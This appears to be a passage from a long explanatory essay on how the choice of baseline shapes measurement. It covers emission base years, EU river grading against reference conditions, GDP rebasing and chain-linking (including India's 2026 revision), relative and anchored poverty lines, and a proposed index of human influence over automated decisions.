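| Paris Agreement (2021 update), for 2030 | 418–456 | 25–31% lower | 40–45% lower |

Canada expressed the first pledge as a cut to 6% below 1990 emissions and the second as a cut to 17% below 2005 emissions. The second pledge allowed 58 million tonnes more emissions a year and had a later deadline, even though its percentage was almost three times as large. Changing the base year removed 15 years of rising emissions from the comparison.

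A recent base year usually has better data, and a government can fairly say that it should answer for what happens from now on. But countries have tended to choose a recent year when their emissions that year were high. Japan's pledge for 2030 uses 2013, when it was burning more fossil fuel because most of its nuclear reactors had shut after the Fukushima accident. The European Union, whose emissions fell after 1990, still uses 1990.

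An old base year can make a target just as easy to meet. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia and Ukraine promised only to keep their average emissions in 2008–2012 at or below the 1990 level. The Soviet economy collapsed soon after 1990, and by the late 1990s both countries were emitting over a third less than in 1990. Several other countries in the region negotiated base years from before 1990, when their industrial output was still high. Poland used 1988, and Hungary used the average of 1985–1987.

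The protocol let countries sell allowances they did not need. Suppose a country may emit 100 units a year but emits only 65 because its factories have closed. It can sell the other 35, a surplus critics called "hot air", to a country that would otherwise have had to cut its own emissions. Both countries then meet their targets, but the atmosphere receives 35 more units than it would have without the sale.

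Negotiators in 1997 could already see how far emissions had fallen, and they probably accepted the surplus partly to get these countries to join. In 2012, governments agreed to cancel any part of a country's allowance for the protocol's second period that exceeded its average emissions in 2008–2010. In effect, they replaced the 1990 baseline with a recent one wherever the old one no longer required any action. Russia took no target for the second period. It later pledged under the Paris Agreement to keep 2030 emissions at or below 70% of the 1990 level, which was still more than it was emitting at the time.

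The 1850–1900 baseline has worked better, although it is no more natural a starting point than 1990. Climate agencies apply the same years to the whole world, so no country can pick its own. The IPCC has published its reason for choosing them and its estimate of the warming they leave out, so a critic who prefers 1750 can convert the figures instead of rejecting them. Emission pledges would be easier to judge if governments likewise gave every target in tonnes, along with their emissions in several possible base years.

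As Malhi told Tandon, the date of a reference period matters more than whether people call it pre-industrial. Someone who measures automated decisions against 2019 should call the baseline "2019", not "before AI", and publish an estimate of how much automation already existed that year.

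## Grading against near-undisturbed conditions: the EU Water Framework Directive

The European Union grades each river and lake against what similar waters would be like with almost no human disturbance, rather than against particular years, as climate scientists do. The rules are in *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), usually called the Water Framework Directive. Besides banning any deterioration, it told member countries to aim for at least "good" status in their waters by 2015, with extensions that mostly run out in 2027.

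The directive uses two kinds of reference point. The near-undisturbed condition is a counterfactual baseline, and "good" status is a normative target set slightly below it.

### Reference conditions

A mountain stream and a lowland river would differ even without human disturbance, so countries first sort their waters into types. They can sort rivers by region, altitude, geology and the area of land that drains into them. A small lowland river on limestone, for example, belongs to a different type from a large mountain river on granite.

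Each type of water body has its own reference conditions, which the European Union defines as those with "no, or only very minor" alterations by people. These conditions include the plants, invertebrates and fish that ecologists would expect to find, as well as the water body's flow, physical shape and chemistry.

The European Union lets countries establish these conditions in several ways. They can survey sites that are still close to natural, if there are enough of them to show how much such waters vary. They can use models, either to predict what should live in a given place or to work backwards from historical records and older traces, such as those in lake mud. They can also combine the two methods. If none of this is possible, they can rely on expert judgement. If a feature naturally varies too much to set a reliable reference, a country may leave it out of the grade but must explain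 why.

### From a ratio to a class

For each group of organisms, ecologists calculate an ecological quality ratio, which is the observed value divided by the reference value. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the water matches its reference conditions. Each country divides this scale into five classes. The boundaries in the last column below are invented, since the real ones depend on the country, the type of water and the group of organisms.

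| Class | Living things compared with undisturbed conditions | Colour on maps | Ratio in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No change, or very minor change | Blue | 0.80 and above |
| Good | Slight change | Green | 0.60–0.79 |
| Moderate | Moderate change | Yellow | 0.40–0.59 |
| Poor | Major change | Orange | 0.20–0.39 |
| Bad | Severe change, with much of the normal community missing | Red | Below 0.20 |

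Suppose ecologists score a river by giving each invertebrate family they find points for its sensitivity to pollution, then adding up the points. The river scores 136, and they estimate that undisturbed rivers of the same type score 200. Its ratio is 136/200 = 0.68, which puts it in the "good" class. But if their estimate of 200 is wrong by 15%, the river belongs in a different class.

| Reference value | Ratio | Class |
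|---|---|---|
| 170 (15% too low) | 0.80 | High |
| 200 (correct) | 0.68 | Good |
| 230 (15% too high) | 0.59 | Moderate |

The river is the same in all three rows, but only in the last one does the government have to restore it.

Errors of this kind matter most near the top of the scale. A reference that is 15% too high divides every ratio by 1.15, so a good river drops to moderate if its true ratio is between 0.60 and 0.69, nearly half of the good range, while a poor river drops to bad only if its true ratio is between 0.20 and 0.23.

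A wrong reference does less damage to measurements of change. If the river's score rises from 136 to 150, the ratio goes up by about 10% with any of the three references. So a government that isn't sure of its reference value should still keep it constant and report the ratio as well as the class.

### Making "good" mean the same in every country

Countries survey different species and score them differently, so a ratio of 0.68 may indicate a healthier river in one country than in another. The EU deals with this through intercalibration, in which countries compare their methods and adjust their class boundaries so that "good" means the same in all of them.

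Under the directive's procedure, experts from different countries first inspect sites together and choose some on the border between high and good, and others on the border between good and moderate. Each country then applies its own method to the sites in its region. If a site on the good–moderate border scores 0.62 by one country's method and 0.71 by another's, those scores become the two countries' boundaries.

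The work is slow because regional groups of countries have to compare results separately for each type of water and each group of organisms. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/721* sets the current boundaries, following four rounds of this work. Countries still choose their own boundaries below moderate status.

Countries can agree on a standard for "good" through intercalibration and still set it too low, for example if all the experts in a region grew up with degraded lowland rivers. Intercalibration also leaves other differences in place, such as how many local pollutants each country monitors. The European Environment Agency warns that national methods can significantly affect comparisons between countries.

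### Waters that cannot go back

Removing a dam might bring back a river's fish but cut off a city's drinking water. A country may therefore designate a water body as heavily modified if people have substantially changed its physical character and it passes two tests. First, restoring it to good status would significantly harm something important, such as flood protection, shipping or the wider environment. Second, no other feasible and affordable way of getting the same benefits would be much better for the environment. The country must publish its reasons and review them every six years.

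Ecologists grade these waters against their "maximum ecological potential". This is the best state the water could reach if the dam or harbour stayed but its managers did everything possible to reduce the damage, for example by helping fish migrate past the dam. The goal is "good potential", which allows slight changes from that best state. Countries must review the values for maximum potential every six years, since what is achievable can change.

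The lower standard covers only the effects of the physical changes. At maximum potential, a dammed river must still have the nutrient and oxygen levels of an undisturbed river of the most similar type. Ecologists therefore don't mark the river down for fish that are missing because of the dam, but they do mark it down for sewage pollution. Official maps show heavily modified waters in stripes to indicate that ecologists graded them against a different standard.

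### The latest grades

About 40% of the EU's surface waters have reached good status or good potential. The latest figures come from countries' plans for 2022–2027, which mostly use monitoring data from 2016–2021. Whether this is an improvement on the previous plans depends on which countries are included in the comparison.

| Publisher | Countries compared | Previous plans | Latest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
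| European Commission, 2025 | The same 20 in both | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| European Environment Agency, latest | 27, then 25 | 42.4% | 39.6% |
| European Environment Agency, latest | The same 25 in both | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The first row is from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2025), and the others are from the European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters*. The Commission calls its two figures about the same, while the agency describes a continuing decline. An earlier agency release looked even worse, with a drop from 40% to 37% according to Water News Europe's *EEA-report* (2024), but the 37% figure covered only 19 countries.

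Finland and Hungary are missing from the latest data, and removing them from the earlier data too eliminates two-thirds of the apparent decline in the agency's figures. Adding Norway, which is not in the EU, would raise the latest figure from 39.6% to 47%. The remaining changes of less than one point are too small to interpret, given how much countries have changed their monitoring. The data therefore seem to show no clear improvement or decline in Europe's waters.

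Europe's waters are far from the goal of good status or potential. Most countries told the Commission that they don't expect all their waters to reach it by 2027. According to a 2019 review cited in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/805 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), more than half of Europe's water bodies were under some exemption.

The law may change before its deadline. In December 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the directive to make critical raw materials easier to obtain. Wetlands International Europe's *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman* (2026) objects that the Commission presented no evidence that the directive was obstructing mines. Euractiv's *Von der Leyen songe à une nouvelle législation européenne sur l'eau* reported in September 2026 that the Commission might drop the revision in favour of a broader water law.

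### Whether the standard is fair

One objection is that too few undisturbed waters are left to serve as references. Air pollution affects 59% of the EU's water bodies, and physical changes such as dams and drainage affect 57%. In parts of the Netherlands, Belgium and northern Germany, over 90% of waters fall short of good status, so an ecologist there will struggle to find a near-natural lowland river.

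Countries may be tempted to base the reference on the best surviving rivers. If those rivers have already lost 15% of their invertebrate score, the reference in the earlier example falls from 200 to 170, and a river that should be graded good is graded high. This would be shifting baseline syndrome in an official standard. Ecologists can guard against it by checking surviving sites against historical records and sediments. This check works well for algae, whose shells last for centuries in lake mud, but less well for the insects of a fast river, which leave few traces. The objection therefore holds for some types of water, and countries should publish a margin of error with the references for those types.

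Climate change raises a different problem because it may make the reference unattainable. Suppose warming alone would reduce an undisturbed river's score from 200 to 170. No local authority could then restore the river to 200, however clean it made the water. It seems unfair to mark the authority down for this, and lowering the reference to 170 would avoid doing so. Our river's ratio would rise from 0.68 to 0.80, and its status would change from good to high.

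But the warming is also a human disturbance, and the directive's definition of high status rules out signs of human disturbance in water temperature. Lowering the reference would remove the damage from the record. It would be better to keep the reference and change the goal. The directive already allows a less strict goal for a water body when the normal one is infeasible or disproportionately expensive, subject to conditions and a review every six years. Governments could also publish both ratios, 0.68 to show how far the river is from its undisturbed state and 0.80 to show how well the authority has done with what it can control.

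The most common complaint is about the "one out, all out" rule, under which the worst element decides the class. If a river's algae, plants and invertebrates are good but its fish are moderate, the river is moderate. Suppose all four were moderate ten years ago, and a new sewage works has since improved everything except the fish, which a weir still keeps out. The river's class has not changed, so the money spent on the works appears to have achieved nothing.

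The Commission acknowledges that in practice the rule obscures improvements, including better results for algae in lakes and for invertebrates in lakes and rivers.

The rule also makes waters look worse as monitoring gets better. Suppose a river is truly good on five elements, but each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly showing a failure. The chance that the river wrongly fails overall is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten elements it is 65%. Even if every test were perfect, measuring another element could only lower the class or leave it unchanged. The number of Polish waters in good status or potential fell by 22.9% between the last two sets of plans, and the Commission thinks such falls may be largely due to better knowledge.

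Defenders of the rule can reply that averaging the elements would be worse, because clean water would make up for missing fish and a government could reach "good" by fixing whatever was cheapest. This is a strong argument for letting the worst element decide whether a river passes, but the grade for each element should be published too. Anyone who wants to know whether a policy is working needs to compare those grades over time, using only the elements that ecologists measured in both periods.

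### Grading human influence the same way

An agency could calculate a similar ratio for human influence. If officials fully re-examine 80% of disputed decisions in benefit offices with little or no AI, and 52% in an office that relies on AI, that office's ratio is 52/80 = 0.65. As with rivers, each institution has to be compared with a reference of the same type, because a court and a benefit office would differ even without AI.

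Researchers would need to choose the reference offices soon, while some offices still use little AI, and keep measuring them. Even these offices will have some exposure to AI, much as polluted air reaches remote lakes. Staff may consult chatbots on their own, and claimants may use chatbots to write appeals.

Ecologists can reasonably treat an undisturbed river as healthy, but an office without AI may be slow and careless, and may ignore most complaints. If software frees officials to re-examine more disputes, the ratio will exceed 1, so the scale should allow values above 1. A low reference could also make a bad office look good, so the agency should publish the 52% as well as the ratio.

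The agency should set its class boundaries before anyone knows which offices will fail, or managers will argue for boundaries that suit them. As in intercalibration, auditors from several agencies could read the same case files and agree on where "good" ends.

Some domains can't return to their former state. Banks use software to screen card payments for fraud, and nobody could check each payment by hand in the second or two available. A more useful reference point for such a system would be the most influence people could have over it while it keeps running. They could set its rules, shut it down, and review the payments it blocks.

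The limits on the EU's lower standard are worth copying too. A bank that has to process payments quickly can be excused from having a person approve each one, but it should still let customers appeal to a person afterwards. Many organisations would like the easier standard, so each should have to show that returning decisions to people would cause serious harm, and show it again every few years. Published results should clearly mark the domains held to the easier standard, as the striped maps do for dammed rivers.

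## Changing the base year and linking series: official index numbers

Ecologists try to keep a river's reference conditions fixed, but economic statisticians deliberately replace their reference year every few years. They do this because a price list from 1990 is a poor guide to an economy where people now buy different things. This is called rebasing, and it means moving the base year, weights or threshold of a published series to a newer year. Some governments also rebase their poverty lines. Rebasing can change growth rates from decades ago. Anyone who runs an index of human influence for long will face the same problem, because the tasks that people and AI perform will change.

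### Adding coffee to tea

Economists use real GDP to measure growth in an economy's output, excluding changes in prices. The hard part is adding up unlike goods. Suppose a shop sells only packets of coffee and tea. In the second month it halves the price of coffee, and in the third it puts the price back up.

| Month | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Coffee sold | Tea sold | Takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
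| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 10 | 10 | $20 |
| 2 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 30 | 5 | $20 |
| 3 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 10 | 10 | $20 |

Between months 1 and 2, coffee sales tripled and tea sales halved. To combine the two changes, statisticians weight each product by its price, and the standard formulas differ in which month's prices they use. A price index works the same way, with quantities as the weights. In the table, *p* is a price, *q* is a quantity, the subscript gives the month, and Σ means the sum over both products.

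| Formula | Quantity index, month 1 to 2 | Price index, month 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (month 1 weights) | Σ*p*₁*q*₂ / Σ*p*₁*q*₁ = 35/20 = 1.75 | Σ*p*₂*q*₁ / Σ*p*₁*q*₁ = 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Paasche (month 2 weights) | Σ*p*₂*q*₂ / Σ*p*₂*q*₁ = 20/15 = 1.33 | Σ*p*₂*q*₂ / Σ*p*₁*q*₂ = 20/35 = 0.57 |
| Fisher (geometric mean of the two) | √(1.75 × 1.33) = 1.53 | √(0.75 × 0.57) = 0.65 |

The shop's sales volume therefore rose by 75% under the Laspeyres formula, 33% under Paasche or 53% under Fisher. The Laspeyres formula values every extra packet of coffee at a dollar, although customers bought them only because they cost 50 cents. The Paasche formula values all coffee at 50 cents, including the ten packets that people had been willing to buy for a dollar. Fisher's formula is a compromise, and its quantity and price indexes usefully multiply to exactly the ratio of new takings to old (here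 1, since takings stayed at $20).

### One year's growth at four sets of prices

Until 1996 the United States calculated real GDP at the prices of a fixed base year. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) shows what growth that method would have given for 1998 with different base years.

| Prices used | US real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
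| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

The output is the same in every row. Much of the difference comes from computers, whose quality-adjusted prices had fallen enormously while production soared. As an invented example, suppose computers make up 1% of output at today's prices and grow by 40% in a year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is then 3.4%. At older prices, when computers cost 50 times as much relative to other goods, they make up 34% of output, and the same year's growth is 15.4%.

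Economists call this substitution bias. Production tends to grow fastest where relative prices are falling, so old prices give too much weight to whatever is growing quickly. A fixed base year tends to overstate growth after that year and understate it before. Whelan thinks the figures in the table are, if anything, too close together, because he used broader categories of goods than the official statisticians do.

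The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used to deal with this by moving the base year forward every five years, which improved the figures for recent years but made those for earlier years worse. Moving from 1990 to 1995 prices would have cut 1998's growth by two percentage points, as anyone who understood the method could have predicted. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA’s Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, recall that such revisions became an issue in debates over budgets and interest rates. As an example of the damage to older figures, they note that the fall in American output after the Second World War looked much too large because the calculation valued military equipment at recent prices, which were far higher than those of the late 1940s.

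Whelan's more basic objection is that nobody has a particular reason to care what output would be worth at the prices of one chosen year. The computers of 1998 would have been immensely valuable at 1992 prices, but nobody would have made or bought so many of them at those prices.

### Chain-linking and its costs

In 1996 BEA switched to chain-linking, which builds a long series by multiplying together short-period changes, each computed with up-to-date weights. BEA calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring years with Fisher's formula, using only those two years' prices. Labels such as "chained 1992 dollars" still include a base year, but it only sets the units, so changing it doesn't affect the growth rate of GDP.

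In its manual on quarterly accounts, the IMF recommends chain-linking, preferably with Fisher's formula, though it also accepts an annually chained Laspeyres index. It notes that many countries still use the prices of a fixed year. Chaining removes only the revisions that come from updating the weights, so a chained series still changes when statisticians find better data or adopt new methods.

A drawback of chaining is that the parts no longer add up to the total. In Landefeld and Parker's figures for the American expansion of 1954 to 1957, the main components of GDP in chained 1992 dollars leave 8.4% of the growth unaccounted for. With late 1955 as the base, the gap is only −0.1%. The choice of base also changes the apparent sources of growth. Consumer spending on services accounts for 35% of the expansion with the 1992 base and 28% with the 1955 base, while the share from spending on durable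 goods rises from 6% to 10.5%.

Whelan found economists making mistakes because of this. They subtracted real computer output from real GDP and concluded that the rest of the economy had grown by only 2.1% a year between 1996 and 1998, compared with 3.8% for the whole. This understates growth outside computing because the two chained series aren't in common units. They also divided one chained series by another and reported that information technology made up more than half of real equipment investment. Someone will surely try the same division with AI and GDP. Shares should be calculated from spending at current prices, which does add up, although using current prices causes a different problem for an index of human influence.

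A chained index can also drift. In the shop, the first link of the chained Laspeyres price index, from month 1 to month 2, is 0.75, as above. The second link, from month 2 to month 3, is 35/20 = 1.75, because the weights are now month 2's purchases, when people bought 30 packets of coffee. The product is 0.75 × 1.75 ≈ 1.31, so the index shows a 31% rise in prices although every price is back where it started. Comparing month 3 directly with month 1 correctly shows no change.

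Fisher's formula avoids the error here, since its links of 0.65 and 1.53 multiply to 1. It can still drift in slightly more complicated cases. Suppose customers stocked up during the sale, so they buy only two packets of coffee along with ten of tea in month 3, then return to ten of each in month 4. The chained Fisher index then ends at 0.90, wrongly showing a 10% fall in prices.

Ehemman (2005), in *Evaluating and Adjusting for Chain Drift in National Economic Accounts*, defines drift as the gap between the chained change and the change calculated from the endpoints alone. In the American accounts, drift was usually harmless but occasionally large. Comparing the endpoints is a simple check for drift, at least over a few years. It is less helpful over decades, because the direct comparison suffers from the substitution bias that chaining was meant to remove.

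### India's new base year

India values real GDP at the prices of a fixed financial year (April to March), and in February 2026 it moved that year from 2011-12 to 2022-23. The country's statistics ministry, MoSPI, says in its *Press Note on New Series of GDP Estimates with Base Year 2022-23* (2026) that it chose 2022-23 because it was a recent normal year after Covid and had good data for all parts of the economy.

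The base year needs to be normal because it supplies the weights. If the ministry had picked a year of lockdowns, airlines and hotels would have counted for too little in every year that followed. A year can be normal for a country but unusual for some industries. Indian air transport grew by 19% in real terms in 2023-24, while the economy grew by 7.2%, so 2022-23 was probably not a normal year for airlines. Airlines are too small a part of the economy for this to affect GDP much.

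The ministry published three years of figures from both series, which differed considerably.

| Financial year | Nominal GDP, new series against old | Real growth, old series | Real growth, new series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | −2.9% | | |
| 2023-24 | −3.8% | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| 2024-25 | −3.8% | 6.5% | 7.1% |

Dani and Shrimal (2026), in *India National Accounts Revision*, estimate that the new series lowers nominal GDP for 2025-26 by about 3.1%. The revised growth rates changed the picture of India's economy more than the revised levels did. In the old series, the economy slowed sharply between 2023-24 and 2024-25, but in the new one it hardly slowed.

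### What the base year did not change

Choosing a different base year's prices can't lower nominal GDP, which values each year's output at that year's own prices. The 3% fall must have come from new sources and methods that the ministry introduced at the same time, though news reports tend to attribute all of the changes to the new base year.

The main change in data sources concerned small unincorporated businesses. MoSPI used to survey them occasionally and extrapolate between surveys, but it now surveys them every year. The estimate for trade, hotels, transport and communication in 2022-23 fell by 26%, which suggests that the extrapolations had become far too high. But some of that fall may only reflect output being reclassified to other industries, because the ministry also began dividing the output of companies with several lines of business among those lines instead of assigning all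 of it to the main one.

The most important change of method was double deflation, which adjusts a firm's output and its inputs for inflation separately. Dani and Shrimal give the example of a producer that sells goods for Rs 100 and spends Rs 60 on inputs in each of two years, so it adds Rs 40 of value each year. If a statistician assumes that all prices rose by 3%, real value added falls to 40/1.03 = 38.8 in the second year. If output prices actually rose by 2% and input prices by 4%, real value added rises slightly to 100/1.02 − 60/1.04 = 40.3.

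Mostly for this reason, the estimate of manufacturing growth in 2024-25 rose from 4.5% to 9.3%. Better data raised estimated nominal growth from 6.3% to 8.3%, and the new treatment of prices accounts for most of the rest of the revision. Dani and Shrimal sensibly warn against taking the higher figure as evidence of a manufacturing revival.

Comparing figures across the break led to a political row in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *‘Base year changed, data revised’* (2026) reported that critics and opposition leaders objected to the official growth figure of 7.8% for April to June. They argued that the government had made growth look higher by cutting its estimate for the same quarter of 2025. IANS's *'Based on new series'* (2026) gives the ministry's account of the cut.

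| Date of estimate | Nominal GDP, April–June 2025 (Rs trillion) | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 86.05 | First estimate, old series |
| February 2026 | 80.32 | New base year, sources and methods |
| June 2026 | 80.44 | Updated data |
| August 2026 | 80.00 | New price and production indexes |

The critics measured the 2026 quarter against Rs 86.05 trillion and got nominal growth of 2.6%. That implies a 2026 figure of about Rs 88.3 trillion, which is roughly 10% above Rs 80.00 trillion. The ministry is right that the lower rate is meaningless, because it compares figures from two different series. The charge of manipulation also looks weak, because about 95% of the cut came in February, six months before anyone published the disputed growth rate. These revisions don't always lower GDP. Business Standard's *Previous revisions also caused changes in nominal GDP* (2026)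 reports that an earlier change of base, from 1999-00 to 2004-05, raised nominal GDP for one quarter by 6%.

The critics did have one good reason to be suspicious of the August revision. Mondal (2026) reports in *GDP revisions result of new, improved indicators, not correction of errors* that the ministry insisted it had changed neither the base year nor the methodology. But it had replaced wholesale prices with producer prices in many calculations, and in February it had defined an ordinary revision as one that uses no new data source. It had also warned in February that new price indexes would change the estimates at constant prices, but it had not mentioned that nominal GDP would change too. The revision raised annual growth by only 0.1 points in both 2023-24 and 2024-25.

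The ministry was slow to publish material that would have helped people check the new figures. Its volume on sources and methods was due by August but came out on 21 September, after the row had started, according to IANS's *MOSPI releases publication on data, methodologies for compiling new GDP series* (2026). It scheduled the back series, which will restate earlier years on the new basis, for December 2026, ten months after the new figures. Business Today's *All data sources in public domain, several sub sectors performed better* (2026) repeated the promise to release it by the end of the year, but the back series had not appeared by the end of November. Until it does, the new series has no growth rate for any year before 2023-24.

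India has usually built its back series by recalculating figures with the new methods as far back as the previous base year and splicing the years before that. Splicing means multiplying the old figures by the ratio of new to old in a year that both series cover. Splicing India's total at 2022-23 would lower every earlier figure by 2.9%, while splicing at 2023-24 would lower them by 3.8%. Both choices preserve the old growth rates, which assumes that the old method was wrong by the same percentage in every earlier year. But errors from extrapolating an old survey probably grow with time, so recalculation is better wherever the data exist.

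### Weighting human and automated work

An index of human influence also needs weights, because it has to combine unlike tasks. Suppose people in an office do two kinds of task, each costing 50 a year. AI then takes over one kind entirely, and the cost of that kind falls by 95%, to 2.5. People now do 50% of the work if tasks are weighted by their old costs (50 out of 100), but 95% if they are weighted by current costs (50 out of 52.5).

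The gap becomes even stranger if the office responds to the lower cost by doing the automated task 20 times as often.

| Amount of the automated task | Human share at old costs | Human share at current costs |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 50% | 95% |
| 20 times as much | 5% | 50% |

The human work is identical in all four cells. With current-cost weights, AI's work counts for less as AI gets cheaper, and if AI cost nothing, people would appear to do everything. This is a serious weakness in AI's share of GDP, one of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues proposed for gradual disempowerment, because cheap AI could do most of the work in an economy and still have a small share.

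Old weights overstate the importance of an automated task, just as 1970 prices would overvalue the computers of 1998. They value the task at what people used to charge for it, even if the office now runs it thousands of times for trivial purposes that would never have justified paying a person. They also leave out tasks that didn't exist in the base year, such as checking an AI system's output.

When the office did 20 times as much of the automated task, its total work grew 10.5-fold at old costs, 1.9-fold at current costs and 4.5-fold by Fisher's formula. The Fisher figure summarizes the growth in output reasonably well, but it doesn't show who controls that output.

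Both sets of weights are useful. Weighting by old costs shows how much of the work people once did is still theirs. Weighting by current costs shows how much of the office's spending still goes to human work, which matters if institutions look after people partly because they need their labour. The 95% would still mislead on its own, because spending on human work has halved, from 100 to 50, so the amount should appear beside the share.

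Neither measures influence directly, because the cost of a task has little to do with how much depends on it. A fraud check that costs a fraction of a cent can stop a family's benefits, while paying a person to format the letter that tells them may cost far more. It would be better to weight decisions by what is at stake, such as the money involved or the number of people affected. A panel would have to judge many of these weights, and its members would disagree, so the index should include results under several sets of weights. If the human share falls with every set, the choice of weights matters much less.

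### Publishing the break

An agency will eventually have to change the weights it starts with. It should decide on the date, the new base year and its reasons before it knows how the change will affect the results. Rebasing on a fixed schedule, such as every five years, makes it harder to pick a convenient year.

When the agency releases the new series, it should publish at least three years of overlap with the old one, in as much detail as it can. India did this well by publishing both sets of figures for each group of industries and briefly explaining the differences. A single year of overlap would not have shown that the gap in nominal GDP widened from 2.9% to 3.8%.

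It should also show how much each cause contributed to the revision, which India's press note did not do. The agency can work this out by recalculating one year's index several times, changing one thing at a time. The figures here are invented.

| Calculation for 2030 | Human share | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights, sources and method | 62% | |
| New weights | 55% | −7 |
| New weights and sources | 58% | +3 |
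| New weights, sources and method | 57% | −1 |

A reader who saw only the first and last rows would notice a five-point revision but wouldn't know that better data had raised the figure. The order of the steps affects how much each one appears to contribute, so the agency should choose the order in advance and use it again next time.

The agency should keep the old series online under its own name and go on calculating it for a few years if it still collects the data. India's new series replaced the old one, so there is no old-basis figure for growth in April to June 2026 that could settle the argument over it. The agency should publish the back series and the description of methods on the same day as the new figures. If the back series isn't ready, it should say which comparisons with the past are impossible for now, and print the base year next to every figure.

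## Choosing a fixed or a moving threshold: poverty lines

A poverty rate is the share of people whose income is below a line, so rebasing the line changes who counts as poor. Governments draw the line in two main ways. A relative line moves with current incomes. In Britain and the EU it is usually 60% of the current median income, which half the population is above and half below. An absolute line keeps the same purchasing power, so it rises only with prices. Some absolute lines are based on the cost of food, clothing and shelter. Others, including the UK's official "absolute" line, are anchored thresholds, which means statisticians take 60% of the median in one year and afterwards adjust it only for prices.

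When incomes grow, anchored poverty usually falls faster than relative poverty. In a slump, the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the median falls from £500 a week to £450, so the relative line drops from £300 to £270 while the anchored line stays at £300. A family whose income falls from £290 to £280 is no longer in relative poverty. Another family, whose income falls from £310 to £290, becomes poor by the anchored line only. Relative poverty has fallen even though both families have less money.

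### Two slumps

In Britain, the share of children in relative poverty after housing costs fell two percentage points to 27% in the financial year 2010/11, according to *Households below average income*, Poverty and Social Exclusion's summary of the official figures. Median income also fell that year, by the most in any year since 1981, which left it no higher in real terms than in 2004/05. It fell mainly because earnings dropped 7.1% in real terms, according to *Living standards, poverty and inequality in the UK* (2012), a report by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS). Benefits held up better than wages, so poor families lost less than those in the middle. The IFS pointed out that absolute poverty rose for the population as a whole.

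A minister could truthfully have announced that child poverty was at its lowest since 1984. Much of the longer decline was real, because benefits for families with children had risen a lot since 1998/99. But the latest drop in the poverty figure came in a year when poor families' incomes fell.

Greece had a far deeper slump, in which average household income fell by 40% in real terms between 2007 and 2013. *Decomposing Poverty in Hard Times* (Andriopoulou, Kanavitsa and Tsakloglou, 2020) calculated poverty rates there with a relative line and with the 2007 line adjusted for prices.

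| Share in poverty | 2007 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, relative line | 19.8% | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| Everyone, line anchored in 2007 | 19.8% | 48.2% | 45.0% |
| Pensioner-headed households, relative line | 18.5% | 12.3% | 9.1% |
| Pensioner-headed households, line anchored in 2007 | 18.5% | 41.0% | 35.3% |

By 2016 the relative rate was back where it started, while the anchored rate had more than doubled. For people in pensioner-headed households, relative poverty halved and anchored poverty nearly doubled. Their average income had fallen by a third by 2013, but other people had lost more. A government deciding whom to help first would want to know that pensioners' incomes had risen relative to other people's, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that pensioners were better off than before.

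One objection to the 2007 line is that it exaggerates later hardship, because 2007 was the end of a boom. Eurostat's index of material deprivation, which measures what people can't afford, can be used to check this. It rose by almost 80% over the period, while the anchored rate rose by 127% and the relative rate did not rise. The anchored line may have overstated the increase in hardship somewhat, but the relative line did not show it.

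The relative rate also doesn't measure how far below the line people are. Andriopoulou and colleagues calculated an index that squares each poor person's shortfall, as a fraction of the line, and averages the squares over the whole population. Someone 10% below the line adds 0.01 to the sum, and someone 50% below adds 0.25. Even with the relative line, this index was 45% higher in 2016 than in 2007. The same proportion of Greeks were poor, but many were much further below the line.

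### Britain moves its fixed line

In March 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) moved the base year of the UK's absolute poverty line from 2010/11 to 2024/25. Johnson (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the department updates the base year every 10 to 15 years to keep the line relevant to modern incomes. The old year had no special merit. It marked the introduction of a child poverty law that Parliament has since largely repealed, according to *What better benefits data means for poverty in the UK*, from the anti-poverty charity the Joseph Rowntree Foundation.

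The immediate reason for the move was a break in the data. The poverty figures come from a survey in which people often fail to report their benefits. In 2022/23, 12% of families received universal credit, the main working-age benefit, but only 9% reported it, according to IFS. DWP now takes benefit income from its own records, but so far only for 2021/22 onwards. It postponed an extension back to 2018/19 until March 2027 after finding a problem in the data, according to its *Households Below Average Income (HBAI) statistics*. Comparing these fuller incomes with a poverty line based on the less complete incomes of 2010/11 would make absolute poverty look too low.

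The table shows how the new data and the new line changed the estimates for 2023/24. The relative figures are from Clegg's *A clearer picture of household incomes* (2026), and the absolute figures are from DWP's *Households Below Average Income* (2026). All figures are after housing costs.

| Group | Change in relative rate | Absolute rate, old data and line | Absolute rate, new data and line |
|---|---|---|---|
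| Children | −2.8 points | 23% | 30% |
| Working-age adults | −1.2 points | 15% | 20% |
| Pensioners | −3.3 points | 9% | 15% |

On the same day, the estimate of relative child poverty fell and the estimate of absolute child poverty rose, although both covered the same children in the same year. Better data lowered both rates, but the newer poverty line raised the absolute rate by more than the data lowered it.

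In 2024/25 the two measures are identical because both set the poverty line at 60% of that year's median. Each gives a poverty rate of 20% for the whole population and 27% for children. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Child poverty stats explainer* (2026) warns that this makes the year's absolute figures uninformative. The measures will differ again when DWP publishes figures for 2025/26.

The main loss is that the official series no longer shows whether poor families today are better off than those of 2010/11. DWP suggests adding the change before the break to the change after it, but for absolute poverty this would combine changes measured against two different lines. Johnson said the move left key trends unchanged, which is only roughly true. Between 2021/22 and 2023/24, absolute child poverty rose from 19% to 23% on the old basis and from 28% to 30% on the new one, although rounding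 may exaggerate the difference between the two rises.

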